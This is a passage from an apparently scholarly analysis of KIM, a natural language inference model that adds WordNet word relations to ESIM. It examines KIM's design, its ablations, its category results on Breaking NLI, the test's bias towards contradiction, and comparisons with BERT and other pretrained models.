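$$e_{ij} = \bar a_i^\top \bar b_j + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}(r_{ij}), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

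The indicator $\mathbb{1}(r_{ij})$ is 1 if $r_{ij}$ has any nonzero entry, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine how much each hypothesis word contributes to $\tilde a_i$, the counterpart of premise word $i$. Synonyms and antonyms get the same bonus, since a reader is likely to compare both kinds of pair.

In the wheat example, suppose "wheat" had equal dot products with "corn" and "field" and negligible ones with the other words (an invented case to show the arithmetic). ESIM would give "corn" and "field" a weight of 0.5 each. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value that worked best with all of SNLI, KIM would raise the weight on "corn" to 0.55. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight would be 0.73.

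### The relation in the word comparison

Aligning "wheat" with "corn" does not by itself tell the model how they are related, and their embeddings are probably similar. To the four parts of ESIM's comparison, KIM adds a fifth, the average of the relation vectors under the alignment weights:

$$m_i = G\Big(\Big[\,\bar a_i;\ \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i - \tilde a_i;\ \bar a_i \odot \tilde a_i;\ \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij}\Big]\Big)$$

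Here $G$ is a one-layer network that reduces the dimension of the combined vector. A shortcut connection also carries the relation values around this layer, so that the hundreds of other values do not obscure them. KIM does the same for each hypothesis word, with the order of the pair reversed.

With the invented weights above, the last part for "wheat" is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0.55)$, assuming WordNet has no relation between "wheat" and "field." A classifier that has learned to associate co-hyponymy with contradiction can use the 0.55 even if no training pair contrasted "wheat" with "corn." For "field," which aligns mostly with the same word in the other sentence, the synonymy number would be the largest.

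The bonus makes a useful alignment more likely but does not guarantee one. If attention goes to the wrong word, the relation shrinks or disappears from the average, even though WordNet contains it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, found such errors among KIM's mistakes. In one pair, a "South Korean" woman in the premise becomes a "North Korean" woman in the hypothesis. WordNet lists "north" and "south" as co-hyponyms, but KIM still chose the wrong label, and Li and colleagues found that its attention did not focus enough on the two words.

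### Weighted pooling

As in ESIM, a second LSTM then turns the comparisons into a vector $v_i$ for each premise word. To ESIM's average and maximum of these vectors, KIM adds a weighted average, in which the weight of a word depends on its relation to the other sentence:

$$a^w = \sum_i \frac{\exp\big(H(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, r_{ij})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(H(\sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, r_{kj})\big)}\ v_i$$

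The small network $H$ turns each word's averaged relation vector into a score. In a plain average over the eight words of the wheat premise, each word counts for 12.5%. If $H$ gave "wheat" a score of 2 and the other seven words a score of 0, "wheat" would count for 51%. Chen and colleagues expected word pairs related in WordNet to decide most labels. But identical words also count as synonyms, so $H$ has to learn to give more weight to "wheat" and "corn" than to "field" and "field."

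A final classifier receives all three summaries for both sentences and picks the label. KIM uses all three additions on the wheat pair, so its correct answer does not show which of them was responsible.

### Scores on SNLI and MultiNLI

On the standard tests, all this raised accuracy only slightly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, the version of the work published in 2018, give scores for both datasets:

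| Test | ESIM | KIM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 76.8% | 77.2% | 0.4 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 75.8% | 76.4% | 0.6 |

The ESIM baseline for MultiNLI is stronger than the one Williams and colleagues ran, which scored about 72%. The SNLI gain amounts to roughly 60 of the 9,824 test pairs. It is statistically significant at the 99% level and probably comes from WordNet, because KIM and ESIM use the same embeddings, layer sizes, learning rate and batch size. Averaging the predictions of ten KIM models raised the SNLI score to 89.1%.

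Chen and colleagues had already gained the same 0.6 points without WordNet, reaching 88.6% in the ESIM paper by combining ESIM with a second network that follows each sentence's grammatical structure. CAFE, a model that does not use WordNet, beat KIM on both halves of MultiNLI, with 78.7% and 77.9%. These scores alone gave little reason to think that looking up word relations was worthwhile.

### Results with less training data

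The gain was much larger when Chen and colleagues trained the models on less data. They drew random samples of 0.8%, 4% and 20% of the SNLI training set, and switched on the three uses of WordNet separately. The smallest sample has about 4,000 sentence pairs and gave these results:

| Where the model uses WordNet | Accuracy | Gain over ESIM in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ESIM) | 62.4% | |
| Alignment only | 66.6% | 4.2 |
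| Word comparison only | 70.3% | 7.9 |
| Pooling only | 63.4% | 1.0 |
| All three | 72.6% | 10.2 |

The word comparison alone provides more than three quarters of the full gain. Added separately, the three produce gains that sum to 13.1 points, but together they gain only 10.2, so they partly correct the same errors. With 4% or more of the data, only the word comparison still helped significantly.

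This fits the information each part receives. The alignment bonus depends only on whether a relation exists, and the pooling uses the relation only to weight each word. Only the comparison receives the kind of relation, which the model needs to distinguish the pair "happy" and "joyful" from the pair "happy" and "sad." A model can learn to align related words from a moderate number of sentence pairs. Similar embeddings make this easier, but they also make it harder to learn which of the aligned words exclude each other.

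The best values of $\lambda$ support this interpretation. Chen and colleagues tested nine values from 0.1 to 50 on SNLI's development data, and the best was 20 with 0.8% of the training data, 2 with 4%, 1 with 20%, and 0.2 with all of it. Because the bonus is inside an exponential, it multiplies a related word's weight by $e^\lambda$ before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. At $\lambda = 20$ that factor is about 485 million, so WordNet practically determines the alignment. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it is about 1.2, so the model relies almost entirely on what it has learned.

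Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of WordNet information, this time using it only in the word comparison. Accuracy rose with more WordNet information at every training set size. With the smallest training set, the large gain appeared only when the model had more than half of the relations.

### More relations and graph embeddings

Chen and colleagues added ten more WordNet relations, for a total of fifteen numbers per word pair, but saw no improvement. Some of the ten link a part to its whole, such as "wheel" to "bicycle." Such a relation rarely determines the label, because swapping one of these words for the other usually produces neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

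They also replaced the five numbers with graph embeddings from TransE, a method that learns a vector for every word and relation in a database such as WordNet. This did not help either. One possible reason is that learned vectors only approximate the database, while a direct lookup returns its contents exactly.

Lan and Jiang (2018), in *Embedding WordNet Knowledge for Textual Entailment*, give some evidence for this. They trained word vectors on 67,935 pairs of nouns so that a network could predict the WordNet relation between two words. A standard network using these vectors predicted the right relation for 90.2% of held-out pairs, but for only 13.4% of 719 deliberately confusing pairs, such as "staple gun" and "musical instrument." The network had apparently learned that "musical instrument" is a typical broad term, regardless of the other word.

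Lan and Jiang got 93.3% on the confusing pairs with a different design, in which a word's vector approximates the set of things the word applies to. If the world contained only a dog, a cat, a tiger and a computer, "animal" would be $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ and "pet" would be $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. Everything in the "pet" set is also in the "animal" set, so "pet" entails "animal." Learned vectors can therefore preserve such relations, but vectors from a general-purpose method may not.

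Wang, Li and Zeng (2020), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Natural Language Inference Based on Knowledge Graphs*, object that KIM can handle only a fixed list of relations, with scores that someone must assign beforehand. Their model follows chains of relations in a larger database, for example from "piano" through "instrument" to "music." It scored 88.9% on SNLI, only 0.3 points above KIM. On the science questions of SciTail it scored 84.3%, compared with 70.6% for ESIM, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to background knowledge. Most of that gap must have another cause, though, because CAFE scored 83.3% without a knowledge database.

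### Word pairs missing from the training data

Lan and Jiang ran a more direct test of when supplied knowledge matters. They added their set-based vectors to a modified version of Decomposable Attention and trained it on SNLI and on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Besides the standard split into training and test data, they made a second split in which the matching word pairs in the test sentences never occur together in a training pair. For instance, if "kettle" in a test premise corresponds to "pot" in the hypothesis, no training example matches those two words.

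| Dataset and division | Without WordNet | With WordNet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK, standard | 84.1% | 85.4% | 1.3 |
| SICK, new word pairs | 81.8% | 85.1% | 3.3 |
| SNLI, standard | 86.2% | 86.5% | 0.3 |
| SNLI, new word pairs | 82.8% | 83.6% | 0.8 |

On both datasets, WordNet helped more than twice as much when the word pairs were new. The gain on the standard SNLI test was not statistically significant. The larger benefit for new pairs agrees with what Glockner and colleagues found for ESIM, which did worst on word pairs it had never seen in a training contradiction. Supplied relations can help most with such pairs. The standard SNLI test contains few of them because its sentences come from the same captions and crowdworkers as half a million training pairs. This largely explains KIM's gain of 0.6 points.

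The gains on SNLI are small even for new word pairs, perhaps because Lan and Jiang's word list covered little of the vocabulary. They used only nouns from WordNet, and their list contained 3,599 of SNLI's 32,497 words, compared with 1,560 of the 2,331 in SICK. KIM's relations cover more of the vocabulary, so it might gain more on the same division of the data.

Some errors remain even when WordNet contains the relevant relation. In one SICK pair, a shirtless man plays football on a lawn in the premise and on a field in the hypothesis. WordNet lists "field" as a broader term for "lawn," and Lan and Jiang's model predicted entailment. The correct label is neutral, because most people don't use "lawn" to mean a football field. KIM could make the same error, since it uses the same relation vector for a pair of words in every sentence.

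## What WordNet knowledge changed on Breaking NLI, and what the score measures

KIM labelled 83.5% of the Breaking NLI pairs correctly, 5.1 points below its SNLI score. ESIM labelled 65.6% correctly, a drop of 22.3 points, although the two models are less than a point apart on SNLI. Glockner and colleagues also tested a much simpler system, a few rules that look up the two differing words in WordNet and ignore the rest of the sentence, and it scored 85.8%.

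### The WordNet baseline

The rules turn the relation between the original word and its replacement directly into a label:

| Relation in WordNet | Label | Example (original → replacement) |
|---|---|---|
| The words are synonyms, or the replacement is broader | entailment | sad → unhappy |
| The replacement is narrower | neutral | wine → champagne |
| The words are antonyms, or share a broader term within two steps | contradiction | sitting → standing |
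| None of these | "other" | |

No pair in the test has the correct label "other," so the baseline gets every pair wrong for which it finds no relation.

Glockner and colleagues gave the WordNet baseline the original word and its replacement, whereas KIM and ESIM receive two whole sentences and have to find the difference. Finding it is fairly easy on Breaking NLI, since every other word has an exact match. But an ordinary SNLI pair usually differs in several places, with no single replaced word to look up. Glockner and colleagues give no SNLI score for the baseline. Its 85.8% on Breaking NLI is best read as measuring how much of the test WordNet covers, given rules suited to the test.

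Glockner and colleagues suggest two reasons why neither system that uses WordNet did better. WordNet may lack some of the relations, and a relation between two words may not carry over to the sentences that contain them. Li and colleagues found an example of the first problem. KIM chose the wrong label for a sentence pair that changes a "sun-lit" neighborhood to a "moon-lit" one, and WordNet does not list those two words as a pair.

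### Where KIM gained

KIM beat ESIM in 13 of the 14 categories, but by very different amounts:

| Category | Pairs | ESIM | KIM | KIM's gain in points | WordNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 109 | 31.2% | 79.8% | 48.6 | 86.2% |
| Countries | 613 | 25.4% | 70.8% | 45.4 | 100.0% |
| Nationalities | 755 | 35.9% | 73.5% | 37.6 | 78.5% |
| Ordinal numbers | 663 | 21.0% | 56.6% | 35.6 | 40.7% |
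| Drinks | 731 | 63.7% | 96.6% | 32.9 | 94.8% |
| Cardinal numbers | 759 | 75.5% | 93.4% | 17.9 | 98.6% |
| Antonyms | 1,147 | 70.4% | 86.5% | 16.1 | 95.5% |
| Materials | 397 | 89.7% | 98.7% | 9.0 | 75.3% |
| Rooms | 595 | 69.4% | 77.6% | 8.2 | 89.9% |
| Instruments | 65 | 90.8% | 96.9% | 6.1 | 67.7% |
| Antonyms from WordNet | 706 | 74.6% | 78.8% | 4.2 | 94.5% |
| Colors | 699 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 2.2 | 98.7% |
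| Planets | 60 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 99.7% | 92.1% | −7.6 | 70.5% |

Countries, nationalities, ordinals and drinks account for about 70% of KIM's net gain. Three of these are the large categories on which ESIM did worst, and Glockner and colleagues attributed ESIM's errors there to the similar embeddings of the contrasting words. The gain is therefore concentrated where looking up word relations in WordNet should help most. KIM had little room to improve in categories that ESIM had largely learned from SNLI, such as colors.

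KIM also does more than repeat what the WordNet lookup returns. It beat the baseline by 23 points on materials and 29 on instruments, two categories in which ESIM had scored about 90% without WordNet. WordNet may place a harmonica and a harp in different families of instruments, too far apart for the two-step rule. KIM can still use what it learned from captions about musicians, while the baseline uses only WordNet.

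KIM leads ESIM except on synonyms, where KIM got about 71 of the 894 pairs wrong and ESIM about 3. The WordNet baseline missed almost 30% of these pairs, so WordNet often records no relation, or a different one, between words that people accept as synonyms. A missing or misleading relation could push KIM away from entailment, where ESIM would have accepted the pair because the sentences look alike. If so, the same feature that helps KIM reject "Mexico" and "Peru" also causes some of its errors on synonyms.

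### Planets

KIM got only 3 of the 60 planet pairs right, one more than ESIM. WordNet must contain the necessary information, because the baseline got all 60 right. KIM may have done poorly because the five relations in its vector leave the planets out, but nobody appears to have tested this.

WordNet treats names of unique things differently from other nouns. Miller and Hristea (2006), in *WordNet Nouns*, report that they checked 24,073 sets of synonyms by hand and tagged 7,671 of them as instances. "Peach" names a class, so WordNet links it to the broader class "drupe" by the usual hypernym relation. Mars is a single object, so since version 2.1 WordNet has recorded it as an instance of a terrestrial planet, with a different symbol for the link. Chen and colleagues built KIM's vectors from version 3.0. If their program followed only the ordinary hypernym links, it would have found no broader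 term for Mars or Venus, so it would not have counted them as co-hyponyms and the vector for the pair would be five zeros.

Chen and colleagues tried ten extra relations and dropped them. One was called "same instance," which supports this idea. Planets are so rare in SNLI that its development data could hardly have shown a benefit from that relation. Li and colleagues found that KIM mislabelled a pair in which a boy takes his first step onto Mars in the premise and Earth in the hypothesis, and they list this among errors caused by relations missing from WordNet. But the baseline scored perfectly on planets, so the relation is more likely missing from KIM's vector than from WordNet.

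KIM's 45-point gain on countries is a problem for this explanation. Miller and Hristea also tagged the names of cities and states as instances, and if they did the same for countries, KIM should have gained little on them. KIM may have used another clue. Identical words get a 1 for synonymy, so when only one word changes, that word lacks the 1 that most of the others have. KIM could have learned to treat the missing 1 as evidence against entailment, even when WordNet offers no relation. But the same clue was available for planets and did not help there, perhaps because SNLI mentions countries more often. Running KIM with the "same instance" relation on the 60 planet pairs would be a simple test.

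The two systems also seem to define co-hyponyms differently. The baseline accepts a shared hypernym up to two steps away, while KIM's feature requires the words to have the same hypernym. If that means only the hypernym directly above each word, the baseline would recognize some pairs as mutually exclusive that KIM's vector misses. That could explain part of the baseline's lead on countries and rooms.

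### The argument from KIM's score

Glockner and colleagues conclude from KIM's result that a model can do well on the test with lexical knowledge alone. They add that the result underlines the inability of the other models to learn this knowledge. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. KIM is ESIM with WordNet relations added.
2. The two models score almost the same on SNLI, so KIM is not simply a better model overall.
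3. KIM scores 17.9 points higher on Breaking NLI, so the added relations must be responsible.
4. A model that has these relations therefore needs nothing else to do well on the test.
5. The other models saw every replacement word in training and still did badly, so they failed to learn how the words are related.

The first three steps are well supported, despite a weakness in the comparison. Glockner and colleagues ran ESIM themselves, but Qian Chen, the first author of both models' papers, ran KIM for them. Chen and colleagues copied the ESIM scores into their own paper. Differences in code or training could therefore have contributed to the gap. Glockner and colleagues do not appear to have trained ESIM badly, since their version scored 87.9% on SNLI, compared with 88.0% for the original.

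Models with matching SNLI scores can still score differently on Breaking NLI. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained ESIM ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI combined, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. The ten models averaged 78.5% on Breaking NLI, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Glockner and colleagues had reported 74.9% with the same training data. A different implementation can evidently shift the score by several points, and chance by about one, but both effects are far smaller than 17.9 points.

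Zhou and colleagues also explain why the scores vary more than the size of the test would suggest. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets pair $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on $N$ pairs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first part comes from pairs that change individually from right to wrong between runs, and the second from pairs that change together. For BERT, a later model pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, the second part makes up about nine tenths of the variance on Breaking NLI, but less than half on MultiNLI's matched data. This is plausible because the premise about children in a kitchen alone produced at least five pairs with different rooms. The 8,193 pairs amount to far fewer independent tests of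 word knowledge.

An experiment by a single team gives cleaner evidence that the WordNet relations cause the gain. In *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Li and Sethy (2019) used SNLI to train a model that aligns two sentences through several parallel attention calculations. In one version, they raised the alignment score of any two words that WordNet relates, with a separate calculation for each of KIM's five relations. This added no parameters, so both versions had 8.9 million. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.4% on Breaking NLI and from 87.2% to 88.5% on SNLI. KIM also still scored far higher than ESIM when Li and colleagues later ran both models.

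Glockner and colleagues took 706 of the test's antonym pairs from WordNet, the database KIM consults, which could have favored KIM. But KIM gained only 4.2 points on these pairs, compared with 16.1 on antonyms from other sources. Without the 706 pairs, KIM's lead over ESIM would be slightly larger, at about 19 points.

KIM's 78.8% on these pairs is puzzling, since WordNet contains the relation and the baseline scored 94.5%. The SNLI training data may be part of the reason. Dasgupta and colleagues found that among SNLI's high-overlap pairs containing opposites, entailments are slightly more common than contradictions. Such data gives a model little evidence that an antonym indicates contradiction when the rest of the sentence matches.

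### Whether word knowledge is enough

The claim that a model needs nothing besides word relations is harder to defend. For one thing, a model has to learn what to do with them. Li and Sethy trained their model with and without the WordNet relations, and then tested each version both ways:

| Relations during training | Relations during testing | SNLI | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.5% | 81.3% |
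| Yes | No | 79.6% | 57.2% |
| No | Yes | 84.6% | 51.0% |
| No | No | 87.4% | 48.2% |

Supplying the relations only at test time added less than three points on Breaking NLI and lowered the SNLI score. The versions compared are those that did best on SNLI's development data, and their layers differ somewhat, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a model that never saw the relations in training could make almost no use of them.

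The systems also need SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. WordNet records that a saxophone and an electric guitar are both musical instruments, but not that a man holding one cannot be holding the other. The baseline's rules label every pair of such co-hyponyms a contradiction, and KIM learns to do this from SNLI's labels. The categories other than synonyms and the two groups of antonyms consist mainly of co-hyponyms and contain 5,446 pairs, or two thirds of the test. Someone who applied the older RTE convention to these pairs could know every word and still answer "neutral" to most of them.

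The workers seem to have felt this difficulty. Their kappa for contradiction was 0.61, compared with 0.77 in SNLI, while for entailment it was 0.90, compared with 0.69. They agreed more easily that "happy" and "joyful" mean the same thing than that two different objects mean two different events. In their 2025 work on reference in NLI, Chen and colleagues (a different team from KIM's) proposed a separate label, "ambiguous", for cases where a reader cannot establish whether two sentences refer to the same things. Many of the co-hyponym pairs might get that label if they appeared without SNLI's instructions.

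The experiments show only that the models learned too little about word relations from SNLI, not that they are unable to learn them. ESIM did better when MultiNLI was added to its training data. Glockner and colleagues' other conclusion, that learning from examples is inefficient, is weaker and better supported.

### Always answering contradiction

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions. A program that answered "contradiction" every time, without reading either sentence, would score

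$$\frac{7{,}164}{8{,}193} = 87.4\%$$

This is higher than the scores of the WordNet baseline, KIM and every other system that Glockner and colleagues tested. A system can therefore get good overall accuracy on Breaking NLI without any lexical knowledge. A model can also improve its score by answering "contradiction" more often, whether or not it knows more about words.

This could explain some of KIM's advantage. Li and Sethy say the imbalance is why their own model's gain in accuracy comes mainly from contradictions. With WordNet, its recall on contradictions rose from 41% to 80%, while its recall on entailments fell from 98% to 92%. KIM similarly improved by a large margin in most categories but did worse on synonyms.

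One way to correct for the imbalance is to give entailments and contradictions equal weight. The table below approximates this using the published results by category, with synonyms counting for half the score and the other 13 categories together counting for the other half. The combined figures for the 13 categories and the averages are calculated from the published results.

| System | Published accuracy | Synonyms | All other categories | Average of the two |
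|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | | about 0% | about 98% | about 49% |
| ESIM | 65.6% | 99.7% | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| WordNet baseline | 85.8% | 70.5% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| KIM | 83.5% | 92.1% | 82.5% | 87.3% |

KIM's lead over ESIM shrinks from 17.9 points to about 7, and the baseline falls slightly behind ESIM. Always giving the same answer, which had the best overall accuracy, now has by far the worst score. The calculation is rough because at least 88 entailments lie outside the synonym category. It also counts each synonym pair about eight times as much as any other pair. This weighting is no more natural than the original, but the change in scores shows that the size of KIM's lead depends strongly on the mix of labels.

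A general shift towards contradiction is unlikely to explain all of KIM's gain over ESIM. If ESIM had changed entailment answers to contradiction at random, it would have had to change about 8% of them to fall from 99.7% to KIM's 92.1% on synonyms. This would have raised its accuracy in the other categories by at most about 3 points, but KIM's accuracy there was 21 points higher than ESIM's. A shift that began with the pairs on which ESIM was least certain could have raised accuracy more. To rule that out, someone would have to adjust ESIM until it matched KIM on synonyms and then compare the two on the other categories.

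Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the new test set's bias towards contradiction makes it unsuitable for training or as the main test of an NLI system. They recommend using it in addition to the SNLI test set, where a model that always answers "contradiction" would score only 33%. Using both tests also counts in KIM's favor, because KIM has the higher score on each.

Using both tests only partly solves the problem. A model could become much more likely to label pairs of nearly identical sentences as contradictions without lowering its SNLI score much, because SNLI contains very few such pairs. The baseline has no SNLI score, so it can't be checked this way.

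MultiNLI provides a small test of whether KIM's advantage extends to sentences that people wrote freely. Williams and colleagues had tagged 495 development pairs from each half of MultiNLI by the kinds of inference involved, and Chen and colleagues compared the two models on them. On the matched pairs tagged for antonyms, KIM and ESIM both scored 76.5%. On the mismatched ones, KIM scored 75.0% and ESIM 70.0%, a gap that could be one pair in 20. These samples are too small to show much either way, though Chen and colleagues take the results as evidence that WordNet helps with unfamiliar kinds of text. On the pairs tagged for word overlap, KIM scored about three points lower than ESIM in both halves.

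### What the entailment and neutral pairs test

Almost all the entailment pairs use synonyms, although Glockner and colleagues also meant to include hypernyms. Li and colleagues checked the 982 entailment pairs by hand and found only 32 that are not paraphrases. In the other 950, each sentence entails the other, as when the swapped words are "happy" and "joyful." The test therefore rarely requires a model to know that one word is broader than another, as "wine" is broader than "champagne."

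The opposite step, from a broader word to a narrower one, normally produces a neutral pair, and Breaking NLI has only 47 neutral pairs. A system that never answered "neutral" would lose at most 0.6 points. So although KIM's vector has separate numbers for hypernyms and hyponyms, its 83.5% score barely measures whether the model uses them correctly.

Li and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in the 32 one-way entailments. A model that distinguishes the broader word from the narrower one should no longer predict "entailment" after the swap, so a larger drop in accuracy against the original label is better. KIM's accuracy fell by 78 points and ESIM's by 25. A fixed preference for one label can't explain KIM's larger drop, because a model that always gave the same answer would show no change. With only 32 pairs the estimate is imprecise, but it is some of the best evidence that KIM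 uses the content of the relations and is not just more likely to reject near-identical sentences.

Some of the labels are also inconsistent. In one premise, a woman at an outdoor market sits among "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things." The gold label is contradiction when "tomatoes" is replaced with "pumpkins", but neutral when it is replaced with "carrots". Nothing in the sentences justifies the difference, since the woman is selling many other things and both hypotheses could be true. Li and colleagues report a number of such cases, without giving a count, and left them out of their error analysis.

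These inconsistencies probably did little to widen the gap between KIM and ESIM, which were scored against the same labels. They matter more for small differences between high scores. They also can't explain most of KIM's remaining errors, because *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports accuracies of 92% to 94% for BERT models on the same labels.

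## Reruns with pretrained models and later ways of adding knowledge

BERT labels more than 90% of the Breaking NLI pairs correctly without using WordNet, because it was pretrained. In pretraining, a network learns by predicting words in a huge amount of ordinary text before it sees any labelled sentence pairs. Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and to tell whether one sentence followed another. OpenAI's first GPT model learned to predict the next word. Researchers then fine-tune the pretrained network by training it further on a dataset such as SNLI.

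### Word relations in raw text

GloVe embeddings come from raw text too, but they reflect only which words tend to appear near each single word, so "hot" and "cold" get similar embeddings. Phrases that contain both words are more informative. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2018) give the examples "too hot or too cold" and "neither hot nor cold" in *pair2vec*. Hardly anyone writes "neither happy nor joyful," so a network that has to guess the last word of "neither hot nor ..." does better if it learns which words are opposites.

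Joshi and colleagues used such phrases to learn a vector for each pair of words. One network turns the words $x$ and $y$ into a vector $R(x,y)$, and another turns the phrase $c$ around them into a vector $C(c)$. For every pair and phrase that occur together in Wikipedia, training tries to increase

$$\log \sigma\big(R(x,y)\cdot C(c)\big) + \sum_{(x',y',c')} \log \sigma\big(-R(x',y')\cdot C(c')\big)$$

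Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sum runs over false examples, each made by replacing $x$, $y$ or $c$ with something else. Training moves the vector for a pair towards the phrases the pair occurs in and away from others. Some false examples are deliberately hard. For instance, replacing "Oregon" with "California" helps the network learn that Portland is in Oregon and not California, although the two states have similar embeddings.

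Joshi and colleagues then added these vectors to ESIM at the point where KIM adds its WordNet relations. With training on SNLI and MultiNLI, this raised ESIM's accuracy on Breaking NLI from 77.0% to 92.9%, compared with 87.7% for KIM. Raw text can therefore supply the word knowledge this test requires, and here it supplied more than WordNet did. This may be because the vectors can relate words that have no direct link in WordNet, such as "bronze" and "statue."

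The phrases seem to matter more than simply adding extra vectors. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the pair vectors with the difference between two ordinary word vectors, a question-answering model gained only 0.3 points of F1, compared with 2.8 from the pair vectors. They did not run this check on NLI.

### What the models got wrong

Li and colleagues trained ten models on SNLI and tested them on Breaking NLI. They report recall and precision for each label. Precision is the share of times a model is correct when it gives that label. The last three columns below are calculated from those figures and the number of pairs with each label.

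| Model | Recall on contradictions | Recall on entailments | Overall accuracy (calculated) | Wrong "entailment" answers (calculated) | Wrong "neutral" answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 46.6% | 99.4% | 52.7% | about 3,300 | about 500 |
| GPT | 72.6% | 84.9% | 74.0% | about 300 | about 1,800 |
| DenseNet with dynamic attention | 73.2% | 90.8% | 74.9% | about 1,400 | about 600 |
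| KIM | 79.0% | 97.3% | 80.8% | about 1,200 | about 350 |
| BERT | 93.0% | 98.0% | 93.2% | about 240 | about 250 |

Of the five models, only BERT beats the 87.4% accuracy of always answering "contradiction." Its recall is above 90% on both main labels, so a preference for one of them can't explain its score.

About 86% of ESIM's errors were wrong "entailment" answers, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap or similar embeddings. KIM made about a third as many errors of this kind. GPT made far fewer, but it wrongly answered "neutral" about 1,800 times. It may have given some of those answers because it treated the two sentences as possibly describing different events, even if it had learned how the words were related. Fine-tuning on SNLI should have trained it to treat them as describing the same event, though, and the results have no breakdown by category that would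 settle the question.

The pretrained models also did well when Li and colleagues swapped the sentences in the 32 one-way entailments. A larger drop in accuracy is better on this test, and accuracy fell by 97 points for BERT and 84 for GPT, compared with 78 for KIM. On this small sample, both pretrained models distinguished broader words from narrower ones at least as well as KIM.

### Models without external knowledge

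The DenseNet model's result counts against the claim by Glockner and colleagues that models without WordNet cannot learn word relations. The model encodes each sentence separately and has no external knowledge source, yet it scored 22 points higher than ESIM and about the same as GPT. Its densely connected layers and its form of attention both contributed. It scored about 53% with an LSTM in place of those layers and about 68% with a more common form of attention (both figures are calculated).

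In *KETM*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report an even higher score for RE2, a model that aligns the two sentences several times. Without added knowledge, RE2 labelled 80.9% of the pairs correctly, although it beat ESIM by only 0.7 points on SNLI. A model's design can evidently change its Breaking NLI score by 15 points or more. The gap between ESIM and KIM is therefore weaker evidence that external knowledge helps, because KIM also differs from ESIM in design. Li and Sethy avoid this problem by comparing two versions of one model that have the same number of parameters.

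Pretraining also helps more in some forms than in others. ELMo is a pretrained recurrent network whose outputs replace or supplement a model's word embeddings. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding it to ESIM raised accuracy by less than two points, to 54.5% (calculated). In tests by Joshi and colleagues, who also trained on MultiNLI, it raised accuracy from 77.0% to 84.6%. When Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019) replaced GloVe vectors with BERT's in a recurrent model called match-LSTM, its score fell from 65.1% to 59.4% (*Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*).

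The fine-tuned BERT scored over 30 points higher than that, probably because it reads the premise and hypothesis as one text, so the attention it learned in pretraining also compares words across the two sentences. A recurrent model that only receives pretrained vectors has to learn this comparison from NLI data.

### Differences between reruns

KIM beat ESIM in each of the three studies that give scores for both and have some claim to be separate runs, but the gap varied widely:

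| Study | Training data | ESIM | KIM | KIM's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues | SNLI | 65.6% | 83.5% | 17.9 |
| Li and colleagues (calculated) | SNLI | 52.7% | 80.8% | 28.1 |
| Joshi and colleagues | SNLI + MultiNLI | 77.0% | 87.7% | 10.7 |

Most of the variation comes from ESIM. With SNLI as the only training data, its two scores differ by 13 points, while KIM's differ by less than three. Li and colleagues used publicly released code for ESIM and do not explain the lower score. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of only one point between training runs. The gap is smaller in the third study probably largely because MultiNLI helps a model without WordNet learn more word relations.

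None of these runs is clearly independent of KIM's developers. Three KIM developers co-wrote the paper reporting Li and colleagues' rerun, including Qian Chen, who ran KIM for Glockner and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues are a separate team, but they thank Chen and others for help with the evaluation. Two later papers also give scores for KIM. Kapanipathi and colleagues took their 83.1% from earlier work, and Jiang and colleagues list 83.8% without marking it as their own result. A fully independent rerun would be useful, mainly to establish the size of KIM's advantage.

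The two studies agree more closely on BERT than on GPT. BERT scored 93.2% (calculated) in Li and colleagues' study and 91.1% in Li and Sethy's. GPT scored 74.0% (calculated) in the first, well below KIM, and 83.8% in the second, level with KIM. The claim that pretraining can replace WordNet on this test therefore rests mostly on BERT's results.

### Whether BERT and WordNet complement each other

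Li and colleagues tested whether BERT still lacked some relations that WordNet records. They used the antonym test from the NLI stress tests, a 2018 suite of automatically edited MultiNLI sentences. On the matched half, BERT scored 56.1%, KIM 49.1%, ESIM 32.0% and GPT 30.4%. The researchers then counted how often at least one of two models was right, which is the highest accuracy possible from choosing between the two models' answers.

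| Model paired with BERT | Accuracy alone | Either model right | Accuracy on pairs BERT missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIM | 49.1% | 65.2% | 20.7% |
| ESIM | 32.0% | 61.6% | 12.5% |
| GPT | 30.4% | 58.0% | 4.3% |

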